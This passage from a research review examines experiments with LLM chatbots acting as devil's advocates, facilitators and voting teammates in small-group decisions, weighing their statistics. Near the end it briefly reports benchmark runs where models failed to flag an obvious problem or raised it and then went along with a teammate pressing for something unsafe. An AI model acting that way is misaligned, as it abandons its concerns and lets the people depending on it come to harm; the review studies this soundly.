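A gain of 0.135 standard deviations is about 6 or 7 percentage points, or half a case out of every eight. The gain came mainly from the familiar kinds of defendant rather than those on whom RiskComp was weakest. None of the devil's advocates reliably reduced over-reliance, although that was the main reason for trying them.

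The evidence for the gain is also weak. A standard correction for testing four versions would raise the p-value from 0.047 to about 0.19. An experiment of this size would usually detect only effects of about 0.19 standard deviations or more, so a smaller measured effect that just reaches significance could easily be an overestimate.

The paper also reports that groups followed wrong advice slightly less with the interactive versions than with the static ones (p = 0.063). But the reported averages differ by only 0.04 standard deviations, and a simple test of them gives a p-value of about 0.5.

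If the gain is real, the interactive objector must have done more than make people distrust RiskComp. It always opposed RiskComp, so it argued for the wrong answer in about 56% of cases. If it had made groups reject both correct and wrong advice more often, by the same amount, their accuracy would have fallen slightly.

The extra accuracy might have come from longer discussions. Members of these groups wrote about 200 more words than members of groups without a devil's advocate (95% confidence interval 90 to 307). A test with a chatbot that only asked people to keep talking would show whether the objections themselves mattered.

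Chiang and colleagues suggest that opposing the majority failed because the model's arguments were not convincing enough or undermined people's confidence. It may also matter that the two kinds of devil's advocate argued for different answers only when the majority and RiskComp disagreed. In those cases, the one that opposed the majority argued for RiskComp's answer, so members heard the AI's side twice.

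### More accurate groups that thought less of their teamwork

Groups with an interactive devil's advocate that argued against the AI had the highest accuracy but rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5. They also gave the lowest ratings to their teammates' information, scoring its usefulness at 3.82, compared with 4.41 in groups without a devil's advocate, and its precision at 3.94, compared with 4.39.

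The researchers think constant argument may have caused discomfort. Participants also got no feedback during these eight cases, so they couldn't know they were doing well. People who judge a meeting by how smoothly it went might therefore turn off a tool that helps them.

The model's behavior caused some of the irritation. It repeated arguments and asked about facts that were not in the profile. It also replied slowly, so its objections sometimes came after the conversation had moved on. One group decided to ignore it, saying "Let the devil dance by its own". At other times it was useful, as when it reminded a group that a 21-year-old defendant was not a juvenile. It sometimes invited particular members to speak, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

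### Speaking up for a junior member

An AI objector might also help someone who disagrees but is afraid to say so. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes an experiment with 96 people in Korea, in 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Their instructions favoured a safe choice of team leader or contractor, while the junior's favoured an ambitious one.

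Every group made one decision without AI and one with a GPT-4o chatbot that posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half the groups, the junior could also send the chatbot private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own view. The seniors did not know about this channel.

The juniors gave these average ratings from 1 to 7:

| | No AI | AI objects | AI objects and relays the junior's messages |
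|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience of the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The counterarguments improved the juniors' experience, but the private channel made it worse. Juniors had expected the chatbot to get their views heard, then watched the seniors dismiss them. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Relaying the juniors' views through the chatbot kept the juniors anonymous, but it also kept the seniors from knowing that a person disagreed.

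Labelling such messages as from an unnamed member might restore their weight. But if the group has only one junior member, everyone would probably guess who had written them.

It is unclear whether the channel made juniors contribute more. They typed an average of 709 characters with it and 578 without AI. The paper describes this increase as non-significant in its text but marks it as significant in its regression table. The number of messages did not change.

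Overall, the final decision matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot improved decisions. Only 12 juniors tried each version, which makes the size of these effects uncertain.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, also found that counterarguments increased satisfaction, especially among juniors. But their 12 groups match the counterargument-only groups in the other report so closely in size and design that they may be the same people. The two reports therefore should not count as separate evidence.

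### Why groups miss facts that only one member knows

A facilitator's job is to improve the discussion without taking a side. Researchers often test this with a hidden-profile task, in which the best option becomes clear only if members pool facts they hold separately. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus published the classic study of this kind in 1985.

In the version used by *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, three people choose one of three candidates for a university post. Everyone knows that the best candidate is the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Four ratings per candidate are public, and each member privately sees two more. They start with these counts of exceptional ratings:

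| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the first member | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Seen by the second member | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Seen by the third member | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All separate ratings together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

A is the right choice, but each member starts with a different favourite. If members added up their own counts, C would beat A by 7 to 6 because each public rating would be counted three times, so they have to say which ratings they mean.

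Groups tend to talk about what everyone already knows. This can happen even if nobody is biased. If each member of a three-person group has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all three will come up 78% of the time, and a fact known to just one of them will come up 40% of the time. People also prefer to mention facts that support their own favourite option.

### A facilitator that drew out more facts

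*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) reports the larger of the two experiments. Its 1,475 participants formed 281 groups of five, and each group had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. With one point for each good fact and minus one for each bad fact, the right city scored 6 and the next best scored 2. But every member's own information sheet favoured the same wrong city.

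Each group had either no help, a short written reminder to share what they knew, a sixth participant as facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. Neither kind of facilitator had any information about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it, to bring in quiet members and keep a tally of the arguments.

| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
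| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts mentioned favoured the right city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Group chose the right city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups that had GPT-4o in the discussion mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help (p < 0.001), and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. But the human facilitators had no special training, so this is only weak evidence of how GPT-4o compares with a professional.

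The extra facts didn't lead to better decisions. The differences in the last row could be due to chance (p = 0.42). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4o compared with no help runs from about 23 points worse to 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely.

Among groups with GPT-4o, the facts mentioned favoured the right city in 63% of groups, but only 23% chose it. This may be because groups gave more weight to points for the wrong city that everyone had first preferred. In a statistical model, each of these points was tied to the group's choice almost twice as strongly as a point for the right city. Members may have kept defending their first impression, though the experiment did not test this directly.

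Participants found GPT-4o better than human facilitators at drawing out and summarising information, but also more distracting. Its messages averaged 79 words, compared with 9 for the human facilitators. It addressed a particular person in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators. Some people welcomed the prompt to speak, while others felt singled out.

### A facilitator that helped groups agree

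*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* reports a much better result for its hiring task. Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the right candidate, compared with 52 of 92 groups (56.5%) with GPT-5 as facilitator. The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 41 points.

As a facilitator, GPT-5 could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate if the group was agreeing too quickly. After new messages, it scored how useful each step would be from 0 to 100, and took the best one only if its score was above 70. In half of the groups with a facilitator, everyone saw its messages, and in the other half, each member had a private facilitator. Both versions led 26 of 46 groups to the right candidate.

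The experiment counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate. The reported odds ratios for unanimous votes make it possible to work out how the other groups ended:

| | No facilitator | With a facilitator |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose the right candidate | 15 (33%) | 52 (57%) |
| All three chose the same wrong candidate | 8 (17%) | 23 (25%) |
| Members split | 23 (50%) | 17 (18%) |

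The main change, shown in the bottom row, is that facilitated groups agreed far more often. When they agreed, they were right in 69% of cases, only slightly more than the 65% for groups without a facilitator. If facilitation had raised agreement but left this figure at 65%, correct choices would still have risen by about 21 points instead of 24.

Agreement can be a benefit if the member who was right persuaded the others. But some of the split groups probably had two votes for the right candidate, and a majority vote would count those groups as correct. Because more groups split without a facilitator, counting this way could considerably shrink the advantage of facilitation. The researchers could check this with the votes they already have.

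The evidence on shared facts is also mixed. Groups whose members all saw the same facilitator's messages brought up 2.3 private ratings of the right candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator (one-sided p = 0.014). Groups with private facilitators brought up 1.9, which was not reliably more than 1.7, yet they chose correctly just as often.

Groups did not always need to share the facts to choose correctly. In 25 of the 52 facilitated groups that chose correctly, at most one member could have told from their own ratings and those mentioned in discussion that the right candidate was clearly best. The others may have trusted that member or just gone along. Among the 15 correct groups without a facilitator, 6 had at most one such member. Members of facilitated groups also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice than members of groups without a facilitator, for the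 same amount of discussion.

### Why the two experiments may differ

The confidence interval in the city experiment excludes a gain as large as 24 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference. But the designs differed in many ways:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| First favourites | All preferred the same wrong city | Each preferred a different candidate, one of them right |
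| How to compare options | Members judged for themselves | Count the "exceptional" ratings |
| Payment | Same for everyone | Bonus if all chose the right candidate |
| Discussion time | Exactly 10 minutes | At least 5 minutes |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds | When the model judged it useful |
| Argued for other options | No | Yes |
| Knew who held what kind of fact | No | Yes, but not the ratings themselves |
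| What counted as correct | Most members reported the right group choice | All members voted for the right candidate |

The members' initial preferences probably matter a great deal. In the city task, a facilitator had to help five people abandon a choice they all shared. In the hiring task, no candidate started with a majority and one person already supported the right one, so a facilitator could succeed by getting the others to listen to that person.

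The scoring rule may matter as much. Groups in the city experiment often failed even after the useful facts had come out, because they had no rule for weighing a friendly population against high humidity. In the hiring groups, the scoring rule let members prove their case by counting. Such a shared way of judging answers is one of the conditions for an answer to be demonstrably correct, and it allows a good summary to settle the question.

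The GPT-5 facilitator also had partial information about who held the missing facts. For example, it had information about which member held the ratings for funding, but not the ratings themselves, so it could still prompt the group for them. A real chair might know this much about a committee with specialists, but would not always know it about a jury.

These explanations fit the results, but neither experiment isolates them. The simplest test would keep GPT-5 and the hiring task but rearrange the private ratings so that all three members first prefer the same wrong candidate. If the benefit disappeared, that would suggest the starting opinions matter more than the newer model.

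### An AI with an equal vote

The facilitators in these experiments made no recommendations of their own. By contrast, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, gave an AI one of three votes. Twenty English teachers from China worked in pairs, and each pair ranked three school essays with the AI.

The procedure followed the nominal group technique. Like the teachers, the AI scored the essays, presented a ranking, took part in a 15-minute discussion and voted. A majority vote decided each place in the ranking.

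The AI's scores and explanations came from a program trained to grade essays. A hidden human operator ran its side of the conversation, but could use only prepared kinds of questions and answers. For instance, the AI could ask a teacher about an essay they had scored very differently. After early testers called the AI "very aggressive" for stating its conclusions too firmly, the researchers made it sound less certain when the program's confidence was low.

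Teachers valued the AI's view and thought it could make the ranking fairer and more objective. But they gave it a secondary role because it could not take in their arguments or build on earlier points. They disagreed about whether an AI should have equal power.

An equal vote also gives the AI less power than it seems to. With two teachers, the AI's vote decides the outcome only when they disagree, so its influence depends on how often that happens and on whether the discussion changes their minds.

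This exploratory study had no groups of teachers working without the AI, so it does not show whether the AI improved the rankings. It is more useful as a way to find sources of friction, which is how the paper describes it.

An AI member's knowledge can matter more than its formal position. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 teams a hidden-profile task, and some of the teams included a member based on ChatGPT. Teams with the AI member made more accurate decisions than all-human teams when the AI held the relevant knowledge in one place. They did no better when the AI's knowledge was incomplete, like a human member's.

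The successful version helped by giving teams an easier way to get the facts they needed, and a complete fact sheet might have helped as much. Teams whose AI had only partial knowledge also trusted it less and made poorer use of its information, so an AI that is useful as a source of information can still fail as a teammate in the same task.

### How an AI teammate changes the conversation

An AI can influence a group without recommending anything, because people tend to discuss whatever it has just mentioned. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) found that teams were more likely to discuss a part of the task right after the AI mentioned it. In a jury, a chatbot that kept mentioning a defendant's criminal record could affect the verdict even if it never suggested one.

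The same study found that the AI's voice affected social cohesion, or how close people felt to their human teammates. Cohesion was strongest when the AI was unhelpful and sounded robotic. The researchers think people found it easy to treat such an AI as an outsider and drew together against it. Cohesion was poor when an unhelpful AI sounded human. A team may therefore get on well because its members agree to ignore the AI.

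In *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (2025), a GPT-4 teammate often led the planning and drove the group's decisions, but in a socially detached way. The problem here was that GPT-4 could take over the discussion, whereas the teachers' AI could not keep up with it.

An AI may also change how people answer each other. *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate* studies this in small teams making decisions. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out that the size and speed of any such change matter, as well as whether it happens. For group decisions, the most important replies are probably those that question a reason or add a missing fact. If people stopped giving such replies because they expected the AI to do so, the group could make a worse decision even if the discussion stayed polite and orderly.

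An AI that takes up a third of a group's conversation could crowd out good arguments or just replace small talk. Researchers could not tell which by counting messages. They would need to record who replied to whom and whether the reply contained a reason, in groups with and without an AI, and they would need a task with a right answer.

### What newer models could and couldn't fix

Most of these results come from older models. GPT-3.5-turbo, which objected to RiskComp's predictions, repeated itself and lost track of the conversation. The essay grader could not respond to arguments at all. Today's models could do much better in these ways, so neither experiment fairly tests what an AI can now contribute.

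*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests models on teamwork skills such as handling conflict and taking the initiative. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, with 82.2, and the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 51.7. The leading models rarely gave in when a teammate pressed them to do something unsafe. But some runs failed because a model never mentioned an obvious problem, or mentioned it and then went along with its teammate anyway.

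An objector that goes along with the group is useless, however well it writes. The benchmark also can't replace an experiment with people. They may ignore a good point because a machine made it, as the seniors in Korea did, and a better model alone would not change that.

A more persuasive objector would also help only when RiskComp was wrong, and would do more damage when RiskComp was right. If an AI adviser is right 80% of the time, a devil's advocate that always opposes it will argue for the wrong answer in four cases out of five. Chiang and colleagues suggest telling the objector what kind of data the adviser was trained on, so that it can focus on cases unlike the training data. In their experiment, the objector would have objected most strongly about defendants unlike those in RiskComp's training data, for whom RiskComp was wrong more often than right.
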